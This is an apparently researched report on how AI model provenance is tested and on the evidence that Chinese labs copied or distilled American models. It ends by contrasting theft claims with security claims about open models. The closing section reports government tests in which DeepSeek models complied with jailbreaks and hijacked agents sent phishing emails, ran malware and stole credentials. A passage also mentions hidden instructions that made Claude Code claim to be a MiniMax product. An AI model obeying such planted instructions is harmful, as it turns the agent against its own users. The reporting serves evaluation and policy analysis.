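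But twelve models are too few to show how often unrelated models reach 0.927. The statistic also reduces each matrix, which may hold millions of weights, to a single number. Neighbouring layers often have similar values, so each curve contains less information than the same number of independent points would. Two curves that both rise steadily will correlate strongly whatever their origin. The missing controls included a measured false positive rate and a large set of independent models with similar designs.

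Huawei rejected the claim the next day. Its Noah's Ark Lab said the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" and described it as the first large model built entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). The accusers had also found an Alibaba copyright notice in Huawei's published code. The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* reported Huawei's reply that it had used some open-source code and had marked and licensed it properly. That reasonably explains the notice, since a developer can reuse code without reusing weights. The accusers' analysis later disappeared from GitHub, but an archived copy survived.

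In August, Zhang and Goldstein tested the same two models by a different method. They began with the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token inside a model. The two models had 101,486 tokens in common. For these, Zhang and Goldstein calculated the rotation that best turned one model's embeddings into the other's, then found the reordering of the $n$ embedding dimensions closest to that rotation. A score $c$ measures how well the two agree. It would be $n$ for an exact copy, even if someone had reordered the dimensions. For independent models, they estimate the chance of a score this high as at most

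$$p \approx n!\, e^{-c^2/2}$$

The factor $n!$ corrects for trying every possible reordering. With 5,120 dimensions, the estimate falls below 1 only when the score passes about 278. The score for Pangu and Qwen was 3,862, which gives a p-value of about $10^{-3{,}222{,}000}$. Attention matrices and other parts of the models also matched. Zhang and Goldstein concluded that Pangu Pro MoE reuses weights from Qwen2.5-14B.

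The chance of a mistake is far higher than that p-value of one in $10^{3{,}222{,}000}$, because the test could contain a programming error or use the wrong file. Zhang and Goldstein also call the estimate coarse. The controls are a better reason for confidence. The method found no significant link between Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, or between DeepSeek-V3 and Moonshot's Kimi K2. It also distinguished the small models that shared data from those that shared starting weights.

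Zhang and Goldstein also tested the original statistic, from HonestAGI, on a benchmark of models with known relationships. It detected 99.2% of related pairs at a false positive rate of 1%, so the test behind the first accusation was better than its own paper had shown. Zhang and Goldstein's own method made no errors on the same benchmark.

Together, the two analyses are strong evidence that Pangu Pro MoE began with Qwen's weights. Huawei's July denial came before the second analysis, and its explanation about shared code does not account for matching weights. Huawei could respond with checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. If it trained the model from random weights, the earliest checkpoints should not match Qwen's weights. A year after the accusation, *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reported that no neutral party had been able to repeat the calculations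 while the dispute was in the news.

Huawei is accused of presenting Alibaba's work as its own. Even a proven match would not make this a theft of secrets, because Alibaba had published Qwen2.5-14B under a licence that lets others modify and redistribute it if they keep the required notices. A Beijing court has ruled in another case on the separate question of whether copying parameters is unlawful.

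### Pruned, merged and disguised models

Pruning removes parts of a model to make it smaller, so the copy no longer has the same shape as the original. Zhu and colleagues' reordering-resistant test can still compare the two layer by layer. Meta had said that it pruned Llama 3.1 8B to make Llama 3.2 3B, and the test identified which of the larger model's 32 blocks had probably supplied the smaller model's 28. It also indicated that the 8,192 neurons kept in the first block were spread across the original 14,336.

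Heavier pruning weakens the evidence. In *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026), detection rates fell as pruning increased, but removing about half of the weights also seriously damaged the quality of language models. A thief can hide this way only by losing much of the model's quality, unless further training restores it.

Quantising a model means its hash no longer matches the original's, but has little effect on these comparisons. Bin Adil and Aamir compared a 4-bit version of Mistral 7B with the full-precision original. The cosine similarity of their sampled weights, which is 1 for a perfect match in direction, was 0.998. It was 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

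Their tool can also estimate the ingredients of a merged model, which a developer makes by blending the weights of several others. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the parents' weights and $y$ the merged model's, then

$$y \approx \alpha_1 x_1 + \alpha_2 x_2, \qquad \alpha_1 + \alpha_2 = 1$$

Suppose a weight is 0.020 in one parent, 0.030 in the other and 0.023 in the merged model. The blend is then 70% of the first parent and 30% of the second. The tool fits the proportions to about half a million sampled weights, which averages out rounding and other small changes. For one merge with a published recipe, its estimates were within 0.011 of the true proportions.

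A small proportion is easier to estimate than to prove, because adding an unrelated second parent to the calculation usually improves the fit a little by chance. An ordinary fine-tuned model can score around 0.25 on the tool's measure of improvement, and a real merge that was later fine-tuned can score around 0.4. The tool reports a merge only at 0.30 or above, so some real merges will remain ambiguous.

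On 15 public models with documented parents, it correctly identified all 13 parents and made no false matches among 107 unrelated pairs. That is encouraging, but zero errors in 107 tests is compatible with an actual false positive rate of nearly 3%, even if the pairs were independent.

Deliberate disguise is harder to deal with. Besides reordering neurons, a thief can double the weights going into some of them and halve the weights coming out, which in many designs leaves the model's answers unchanged. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, multiply the incoming and outgoing matrices together before comparing models:

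$$M_{ij} = \sum_k (W_{\text{out}})_{ik}\,(W_{\text{in}})_{kj}$$

The sum runs over the neurons $k$, so reordering them does not change $M$, and the doubling and halving cancel out. Trained models of this kind tend to share a pattern along the diagonal of $M$ even when they are unrelated. Thakur and Khoury subtract that common part and compare what remains. In tests with small models, the resulting score perfectly separated fine-tuned, pruned and quantised descendants from other models, and the disguises did not change it. A model merged from two parents partially matched each.

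The method also correctly sorted ten public models with the Llama 2 design into three related and seven unrelated models. But its p-values depend on the number of independent models available for comparison. With seven, the lowest possible value is $1/8$, however large the gap in scores.

No current test detects every way to disguise copied weights. Zhang and Goldstein can undo reordering combined with rescaling, but say that other combinations might escape their method. Bin Adil and Aamir therefore use several measures, so that a thief would have to defeat all of them. If two models differ on direct comparison but match on measures that reordering cannot affect, that suggests somebody tried to hide the copying, because ordinary fine-tuning does not shuffle neurons.

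### Why distillation escapes these tests

Zhu and colleagues count a student model as independent of its teacher if it started from its own random weights, however closely it imitates the teacher's answers. Thakur and Khoury's benchmarks included nine comparisons between a teacher and a distilled student, and in line with that definition, the scores grouped the students with the unrelated models.

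A student model is often built from an existing open-weight model. Comparing weights will then identify that starting model instead of the teacher, whose answers the student was trained on. For example, DeepSeek made one of its small reasoning models by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on reasoning examples from its own R1 model. A weight comparison would link the small model to Llama but not to R1.

If Anthropic compared Claude's weights with those of a Chinese laboratory's published model and found no match, it would have good evidence that the model was not a simple copy. The comparison would not show whether the laboratory had trained on Claude's answers. It also would not rule out a theft of weights, because a thief could run the stolen model in private and use its answers to train a new model from random weights.

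## How strong is the case that Chinese labs trained on American models?

Accusers have published detailed evidence that several Chinese labs gained access to American models and collected their answers. They have published much less evidence that the labs used those answers to train models they released, and no one has publicly measured how much any of those models improved as a result.

### The January 2025 accusation against DeepSeek

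DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on many mathematics and programming tests, on January 20, 2025. DeepSeek had said that training V3, the model R1 was built on, cost about $5.6 million. Within ten days David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, told Fox News there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of this, but neither Sacks nor OpenAI published the evidence.

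The best public evidence of access and collection was API traffic that Microsoft noticed in autumn 2024, which Microsoft and OpenAI linked only tentatively to DeepSeek. There was little public evidence of training beyond V3's tendency to identify itself as ChatGPT, which is weak evidence.

OpenAI linked DeepSeek's employees more firmly to distillation in its February 2026 memo to Congress, which alleged "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines" for the purpose, according to Mahmood. The memo came more than a year after R1's release, and evidence of what employees did later would not prove how DeepSeek made R1.

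The accusation also had a technical problem. R1's distinctive ability was long written-out reasoning, and OpenAI hid o1's reasoning from customers. A lab distilling o1 could have collected final answers and summaries, or tried to trick the model into revealing more, but ordinary customer access did not include the full reasoning traces.

### What DeepSeek told Nature's reviewers

DeepSeek gave its fullest account in September 2025, when Nature published a revised version of the R1 paper after review by eight outside experts. The company described the training in five steps:

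1. It began with V3-Base, a model that had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, mostly from the web.
2. It fine-tuned this model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning.
3. It used reinforcement learning, mainly on problems whose answers a program can check.
4. It fine-tuned V3-Base again on about 800,000 samples. About 600,000 were reasoning samples written by the model from step 3 and filtered for correctness, and about 200,000 covered writing, factual questions and other tasks.
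5. It finished with more reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek also trained a model called R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to V3-Base, without any example solutions. Its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. This is the strongest evidence in DeepSeek's favour because, if the company's account is accurate, most of the improvement in mathematical reasoning came from trial and error on problems with checkable answers, without using another model's answers at that stage.

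A critic can reply that V3-Base had already learned from ChatGPT, and DeepSeek partly accepted this. It said its web data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models and the base model may have learned from them indirectly, but that it had not added them on purpose. According to Nature's news report on the review, DeepSeek told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. One of the referees, Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, said that nobody could be completely sure, but that other labs' attempts to reproduce the method suggested it worked well enough without OpenAI's examples.

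Those replications show that DeepSeek could have done what it described, but not that it did. Many of them also started from Alibaba's Qwen models, whose training data is not public either. The reviewers could question DeepSeek's methods and ask for more detail, but they did not inspect its servers.

DeepSeek's account is specific enough to test. The company said that its earlier model, V2.5, wrote the non-reasoning answers used to fine-tune V3, that people checked them, and that it reused some of this data for R1. Records showing that the data included answers from Claude or GPT would prove the account false.

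### The September 2026 advisory

The US government made its most detailed accusation on September 8, 2026, in advisory AA26-251A. NSA, CISA and FBI named six companies and said which American models each had used. They also named models that the companies had allegedly trained. Five of the companies had already appeared in Anthropic's disclosures or soon would, and the sixth was StepFun, a laboratory in Shanghai.

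| Company | American models allegedly used | Model allegedly trained or improved | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Claude 3.7 to Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 previews, GPT-4 to GPT-5, Grok 4 | V3 and R1 | late 2024 to mid-2025 |
| Moonshot | Claude Fable 5, GPT-4o and many others | Kimi K2 and K3 | since at least mid-2025 |
| Alibaba | Claude 4 models and GPT-5 | Qwen family | late 2025 |
| MiniMax | Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus, several Gemini models | M2 | late 2025 |
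| StepFun | Claude 4.1 and 4.5 models, GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 | Step 4 | late 2025 to early 2026 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | no model named | by mid-2026 |

SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds that Zhipu allegedly used its billions of tokens to develop step-by-step reasoning.

Three agencies with powers to intercept communications may well know things about training that no API provider could learn from its own records. Some of the details they give suggest that they do. They describe StepFun spreading work across a pool of employees' accounts, and software that chose the cheapest route to each American model. They also say MiniMax used hidden instructions telling Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, that it was a MiniMax product. But they do not explain how they know which answers were used to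 train which model.

Part of the advisory also repeats what companies had already published. The agencies refer to industry disclosures about proxy networks, and they cite MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within 24 hours, which Anthropic had reported in February. The advisory may therefore not be independent evidence of that switch. Its claims about StepFun are more likely to be independent, since StepFun was not among the seven laboratories in Anthropic's September report.

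The agencies were more cautious about Beijing. They said that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". If they were using the US intelligence community's standard scale, "likely" means a probability of 55% to 80%. SecureWorld notes that they presented awareness as an inference and gave no direct evidence that the state directed the companies. A government can know that its companies use foreign models, as much of the industry does, without having told them to.

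Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment. In February, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had also not publicly replied to Anthropic when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Their silence is weak evidence of anything, because a company with a good answer might still not want to open its training records to a competitor or a foreign government.

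### Names and dates that do not fit

Public release dates reveal errors in the advisory. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. Of the models on the list, only GPT-4 and GPT-4o were certainly on sale by then. Claude 3.7 came out in February 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 in May and Grok 4 in July.

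The agencies may have meant later versions, since DeepSeek updated V3 in March 2025 and R1 in May, and released V3.1 in August. That would explain some of the list, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September, which is too late to count as mid-2025. Either the period is wrong or the list includes models that DeepSeek used later for something else.

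The entry on MiniMax has a similar problem. The agencies say MiniMax used Gemini 3 Pro, among other models, to improve M2. Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, about three weeks after MiniMax released M2. MiniMax released an updated M2 in December, so the claim may be true of that version.

CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* counts 18 American models on Moonshot's list. Two entries, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and Nano Banana, are the official name and nickname of the same model. Another, gpt-oss-20b, is an open-weight model that OpenAI published under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Moonshot could lawfully download it and train on its answers, so its presence on the list is no evidence of a breach.

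None of this shows that the central allegation is false. Someone who copied model names from intercepted software settings might produce a list like this, with duplicates and nicknames. But a name in a settings file shows only that a company could send requests to a model, which is the first link, and the agencies present these names as evidence of the third. The advisory adds little to the January 2025 accusation about the original R1.

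### Is distillation the core of their strategy?

The agencies call distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the six companies' AI development. They base this on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns to collect model outputs, which don't directly show how much those outputs contributed to the quality of the companies' models.

The answers make up a tiny share of a large model's training data. The agencies refer to billions of tokens across all six companies, and even ten billion would be 0.07% of the 14.8 trillion tokens on which DeepSeek trained V3-Base. A small amount of data can still matter a great deal if a developer uses it late in training, when the model learns how to reason, use tools and follow instructions. "Core" might be a fair description of that stage for some of these companies, but the agencies have published nothing to support it for the whole process, which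 includes pre-training, chip clusters and engineering.

They also argue that DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the data obtained through distillation. The figure comes from a simple calculation in the V3 technical report:

$$2.788\text{ million GPU hours}\times \$2\text{ per hour}\approx \$5.6\text{ million}$$

DeepSeek said in the same report that the $5.6 million covered only the official training run and left out earlier research and experiments. People who took it as the cost of building a leading laboratory's model were mistaken.

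Buying the answers would have added little to the $5.6 million. Ten billion tokens would cost $150,000, less than 3% of that figure, at the 2025 list price of $15 per million tokens for Claude Sonnet's output. The agencies' point makes more sense if "true cost" means what American companies spent on developing the models that wrote the answers. That could run to billions of dollars, but how much DeepSeek avoided spending depends on how much the answers helped. SecureWorld notes that the agencies did no cost accounting of their own.

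### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, in mid-July 2026. On July 22, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, wrote on X that Moonshot had covertly distilled American models on a large scale, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. He also accused the company of obtaining restricted Nvidia chips abroad. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, called the alleged distillation "a heist of invaluable American Intellectual Property". Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable's answers had been used to train K3, according to Chow (2026) in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*.

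Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, responded to the accusation by noting that Fable had become public on July 1 and K3 on July 15, and joked that training a new frontier model in 15 days deserved a world record. Nathan Lambert also doubted the timing. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that other researchers called the accusation "political" and "reckless" and pointed out that a model's output is not copyrighted. The copyright objection is a legal one that would apply even if Moonshot had trained on Fable's answers, so it isn't evidence about whether Moonshot did.

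Both of Xian's dates are slightly uncertain. Gordon (2026), in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*, covered K3 on July 16, and Chinese press reports put the launch in the early hours of July 17 in Beijing, which was still July 16 in Washington. That changes the gap by only a day or so, but Fable's date matters more. By June 19, Lambert had mentioned "Fable becoming API only" on Interconnects, which suggests that at least some customers had used the model before July.

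If Moonshot first gained access to Fable on July 1, though, it would not have had time to pre-train K3 on Fable's answers. DeepSeek's V3, which has about a quarter as many weights as K3, took nearly two months to pre-train on 2,048 chips.

Fine-tuning is much faster. DeepSeek reported that the last stages of R1's training took about 80 hours on 512 chips. Anthropic later said Moonshot had sent almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day operation. At that rate, it could have collected about 450,000 answers in 15 days, more than half the number of samples DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1.

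Xian's reply refutes the claim that K3 was built from Fable, but Moonshot could still have added some of Fable's answers near the end of K3's development. It would have had to rush to filter the answers, train on them, test the result and prepare it for release within two weeks. Lambert's doubt seems well founded for any earlier or larger use of Fable's answers.

On July 21, the day before Kratsios's post, Moonshot denied rumours that K3 was a distilled copy. Huang Zhenxin, who runs its business with corporate customers, said the improvement came from original changes to the model's design, as 李 (2026) reported in *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*. These included a cheaper form of attention for long texts and a new way of passing information between layers. Huang also described a training algorithm that supposedly gets as much out of 20 trillion tokens as others get out of 40 trillion. Moonshot says the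 design changes make K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as K2.

Some of this can be checked. Moonshot published a technical report on the method for passing information between layers in March, before the dispute began. But a better design does not rule out distillation. Most of the improvements Huang described make pre-training more efficient, and a lab could make all of them and then fine-tune the model on Claude's answers. The claim that K3 is not a copy of another model also leaves open whether it was trained on an American model's output.

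Dean Ball, who leads work on strategic futures at OpenAI, publicly attacked K3 for undermining the returns on frontier models but conceded that distillation could not explain its performance. His concession is somewhat more credible because OpenAI would benefit from the opposite conclusion. *On Kimi K3 Its Capabilities and Related Discontents*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, says that distillation from Claude, probably Fable in particular, clearly explains part of K3's performance but nowhere near all of it. It also notes that K3's preliminary score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, lies exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models.

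That score is some evidence against a sudden jump from Fable. It is weaker evidence against distillation in general, because earlier Chinese models may also have benefited from American models' answers. If they did, those answers would have raised the whole trend, and K3 could fall exactly on it even if it was distilled too.

### What came out after July

The September advisory made Kratsios's accusation more specific. The agencies said Moonshot had extracted "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train K3, and GPT-4o data to train K2. They gave no amount, date or stage of training, so they did not answer the objection about timing.

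Two days later, Anthropic attributed over 23 million exchanges between May and July to Moonshot. This greatly strengthens the case that Moonshot accessed Claude and collected its outputs. It is weaker evidence about how K3 was trained, because by Xian's dates only about two weeks of that three-month period fell between the two releases. However, Moonshot could have trained K3 on some of the May and June exchanges with older Claude models, which would be illicit distillation even if Kratsios had named the wrong teacher model.

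In April, well before K3, Kratsios wrote a memo alleging "industrial-scale" campaigns by foreign entities, mostly in China. The Chinese embassy called the accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. Kratsios's wording was more careful in April than in July. The memo described models that *appear* to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported.

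### How much can a teacher's answers add?

The smallest of Anthropic's February figures, about 150,000 exchanges for DeepSeek, shows why people disagree about whether the answers mattered. Assume that each answer was 2,000 tokens long:

$$150{,}000 \times 2{,}000 = 300\text{ million tokens}$$

$$\frac{300\text{ million}}{14.8\text{ trillion}} \approx 0.002\% \qquad\qquad \frac{150{,}000}{800{,}000} \approx 19\%$$

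The answers are negligible compared with V3's pre-training data, but they equal nearly a fifth of the number of samples that DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1. This comparison only gives a sense of scale, because Anthropic did not say when the exchanges took place and nothing shows that any of them were used to train R1. By July 2026, DeepSeek's alleged total had reached 12.1 million exchanges in two weeks, about fifteen times the number of R1's fine-tuning samples.

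Early research suggested that a model gained little from training on another model's answers. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned models of up to 13 billion weights on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70% of the new models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of factual knowledge and other abilities that the training examples did not cover, the models had improved little or become worse. They had mostly learned ChatGPT's confident style. The researchers concluded that building a better base model would achieve more than imitation. In an exception that looks more important now, a model trained on answers collected for one narrow task got much better at that task.

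Reasoning traces changed the picture. In early 2025, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues, in *s1: Simple test-time scaling*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on just 1,000 questions with reasoning written by one of Google's Gemini models. Training took 26 minutes on 16 chips. AIME 2024 has 30 questions, and the results were as follows:

| Training examples | AIME questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 8 |
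| 1,000 chosen at random | 11 |
| 1,000 chosen for quality, difficulty and variety | 15 |
| All 59,000 that the researchers had collected | 16 |

With so few questions, a difference of one or two could easily be luck. The rise from 8 to 15 is harder to explain by chance, and the researchers also found improvements on larger tests. If 1,000 well-chosen answers can do this, 150,000 exchanges is a large number, and the number of exchanges is a poor guide to their value.

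A similar study, *LIMO: Less is More for Reasoning* (2025), shows that the results depend heavily on the model being trained. Yixin Ye and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on 817 examples, and it scored 57% on AIME. An older Qwen model of the same size scored about 10% after training on the same examples. The newer model was pre-trained on far more mathematics, and the examples apparently taught it to use that training. A laboratory with a weak base model could not have caught up by collecting 817 answers, and probably could not have done so with a million.

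Training on a larger set of a strong teacher's outputs can improve a small model more than reinforcement learning does. DeepSeek fine-tuned the 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model on the 800,000 samples it had prepared for R1, and the result scored 72.6% on AIME. The same model scored 47.0% when DeepSeek trained it by reinforcement learning alone. This is the most favourable case for distillation, because the teacher was about twenty times larger than the student. Nobody has published a comparable test with a student the size of K3.

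Experiments from 2026 also gave mixed results. The reasoning traces in *The Distillation Game* helped the student model much more with school arithmetic than with harder mathematics. In other tests, text from a different model made the student worse.

The gain from illicit distillation should also be measured against the best answers a Chinese laboratory could have obtained legitimately, from its own models or a rival's open weights. In *OpenThoughts: Data Recipes for Reasoning Models* (2025), Etash Guha and colleagues compared teachers and found that QwQ-32B, an open model from Alibaba, produced better students than the much larger and generally stronger R1. Claude's advantage over such teachers may be small in mathematics, where a program can check the result. It is probably larger for long programming tasks and tool use, where Claude is especially strong and good examples are scarce. Anthropic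 says most of the laboratories were after these abilities.

CNAS (2026) argues more broadly that the gains matter because Chinese developers keep the advantage they get from distilling each new American model, and better models then help them do research faster. MiniMax, for instance, says that its M2.7 model assisted in its own training. If this process is strong, even a modest gain today could compound. But a laboratory a few months behind can also use its own earlier models in research, so the size of the effect depends on how much each round of distillation adds.

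The labs' persistence is weak evidence of a large benefit, because the answers are so cheap. Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges in three months to Alibaba, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. If each used 2,000 output tokens, they would have cost about $7.6 million at Claude Opus 4.6's list price of $25 per million tokens, and less through a discount reseller. Alibaba announced in 2025 that it would spend about $53 billion on cloud computing and AI over three years, so it might well spend $7.6 million on a slight improvement. The LessWrong essay similarly argues that Moonshot would do this "even if it helped only a little".

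Together, the experiments make it likely that training on large collections of Claude's answers improved some Chinese models, particularly at programming and tool use. They also suggest that the labs needed strong base models of their own to benefit. This evidence falls well short of showing either that distillation explains most of Chinese AI's progress or that it contributed nothing.

### The evidence for each company

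In the table below, "detailed" means an accuser has published specifics such as counts, dates or methods, and "stated" means an accuser has made the claim without showing how it knows. The last column covers only breaches of the providers' terms, not whether anyone broke the law. SenseTime's entry there is mixed because the company allegedly bought some transcripts from data vendors, who may have been the ones to break the terms.

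| Company | Access | Collection | Training | Improvement | Breach of terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | detailed | detailed | stated; the company denies copying OpenAI's reasoning for R1 | none published | detailed |
| Moonshot | detailed | detailed | stated; the company denies that K3 is a distilled copy | none published | detailed |
| Alibaba | detailed | detailed | stated, with Qwen versions named | none published | detailed |
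| MiniMax | detailed | detailed | stated, partly by inference | none published | detailed |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | detailed | detailed | stated | none published | detailed |
| StepFun | detailed | stated, without a count | stated | none published | detailed |
| Xiaomi | detailed | detailed | stated | none published | detailed |
| SenseTime | detailed | stated, without a count | some detail about training runs | none published | detailed for its own use of Claude, unclear for bought transcripts |

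## How does a theft allegation differ from a security claim about open models?

On July 22, 2026, Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling American models to make Kimi K3. The next day two government institutes, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which tested how well the model could break into computers. The accusation was about how Moonshot had trained K3, while the test was about what people could do with it. K3 would be just as good at hacking if Moonshot proved that it had never used answers from Claude or any other American model, and a poor test result would not have ruled out distillation.

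### The two claims side by side

| | Theft allegation | Security claim about an open model |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | A named party did something in the past | People could do harm with the model, or the model could harm its own users |
| Injured party | The owner of the original model | Future victims of misuse, and people who rely on the model |
| What the claimant must show | Who did it, what they took and which rule they broke | How likely and how serious the harm is, compared with what people can do already |
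| Evidence | Access logs, training records, witnesses, provenance tests | Tests of ability, jailbreak resistance and hidden behaviour, and records of real misuse |
| Remedy | Damages, prosecution, sanctions, credit | Better safeguards and defences, limits on use or on future releases |

The truth of a theft allegation does not change over time. Either Moonshot trained K3 on Claude's answers or it didn't, and a complete set of training records would show which. The truth of a security claim can change because it depends on what other models are available. A model that can write working exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) adds a lot to criminals' abilities if no other free model can do it, and almost nothing if ten others can.

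The two claims also need different proof. To convict someone of theft, a jury has to be sure beyond reasonable doubt. To put a foreign company on the Entity List, which makes it harder for the company to get American technology, officials need only "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts". Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) calls this a relatively low standard, but officials still need facts about a particular organisation. A bank can decide not to use DeepSeek without any evidence of wrongdoing, because it is only choosing a product.

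Neither a theft allegation nor a security claim can get back weights that a developer has already published. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints.

Protecting secrets can conflict with safety. Toner told senators that companies must not use fear of theft as an excuse to withhold information about risks. She said companies could disclose test results, safety arguments and whistleblower reports, at least to the government or an auditor, without helping rivals much.

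### How to measure added risk

A model can be capable of harm without making the world much more dangerous. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, therefore ask about marginal risk, the harm that an open model adds beyond what people could already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. Open models deserve separate analysis, they argue, because users can train away the safeguards and run the model where its developer can't see them, and the developer can't withdraw the copies. Their framework has six steps:

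1. Name the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of this harm people already cause without open models.
3. Identify the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm despite those defences.
5. Estimate how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals carry out 1,000 successful phishing attacks a year. In the year after a company publishes a model, they carry out 1,050 and use the model in 600 of them. If nothing else changed, the model's marginal harm is the 50 additional attacks. Counting all 600 attacks would overstate that harm twelvefold.

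Kapoor and colleagues assessed two threats from open models. They judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, because attackers already had good tools for this, defenders could use the same tools with better access to their own systems, and the researchers knew of no criminals who had succeeded with an open model. They judged the risk from sexual images of real people made without their consent to be considerable, because people could fine-tune open image models to depict a particular person and run them on a laptop, and the images had already hurt victims.

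Kapoor and colleagues also applied the framework to seven published studies of misuse and found six of the analyses incomplete. Those six studies could not show on their own that open models had increased the danger, though this does not make them wrong. The researchers acknowledge that the framework does not weigh the benefits of publishing a model against the risks and can't account for a threat that nobody has thought of.

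In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, used the same idea in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. President Biden had requested the report in his 2023 executive order on AI. NTIA concluded that there was not enough evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out future restrictions. It recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence and be ready to act. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, so the report no longer represents current policy.

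### The White House position in 2026

In June 2026 Trump signed an order that allows the government to examine certain AI models in the 30 days before their release. On August 4 the White House showed leading AI companies its framework for these reviews. The framework reportedly exempts open-weight models made by US companies (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*; Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*). Unnamed sources cited in Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) said companies would voluntarily submit only closed American models with the most advanced hacking and cyber-defence abilities. An exempt open model might still face review later if its abilities improved sharply.

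Marginal risk gives some reason to review closed models first, because the best of them are more capable. It also gives a reason to review strong open models before release, because their developers cannot withdraw them afterwards. The public can't tell how officials weighed these points. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted in October that the administration had not published the framework and that it was unclear which models it covered.

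*The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House also left open-weight AI off its August list of 15 technologies critical to national security. The omission is weak evidence of a settled policy, since the White House science office still had to produce a separate plan for AI.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent tried to separate the two issues in July, when he said that open source is not "open season". On that view, a company may publish its model's weights, but doing so does not excuse stealing from a competitor to make the model.

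### Government tests of Chinese models

In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software engineering and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

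CAISI also tested hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions that divert an AI agent from its user's task. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents built on the American models. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. A company choosing software may care more about this result than the jailbreaking one, because hijacking endangers the model's user, whereas jailbreaking mainly endangers other people.

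Some harmful behaviour appears only in certain conversations, so tests may miss it. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models it tested. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking two months later, the model agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek's R1 wrote seriously flawed code in 19% of ordinary tests, but in 27% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial system in Tibet.

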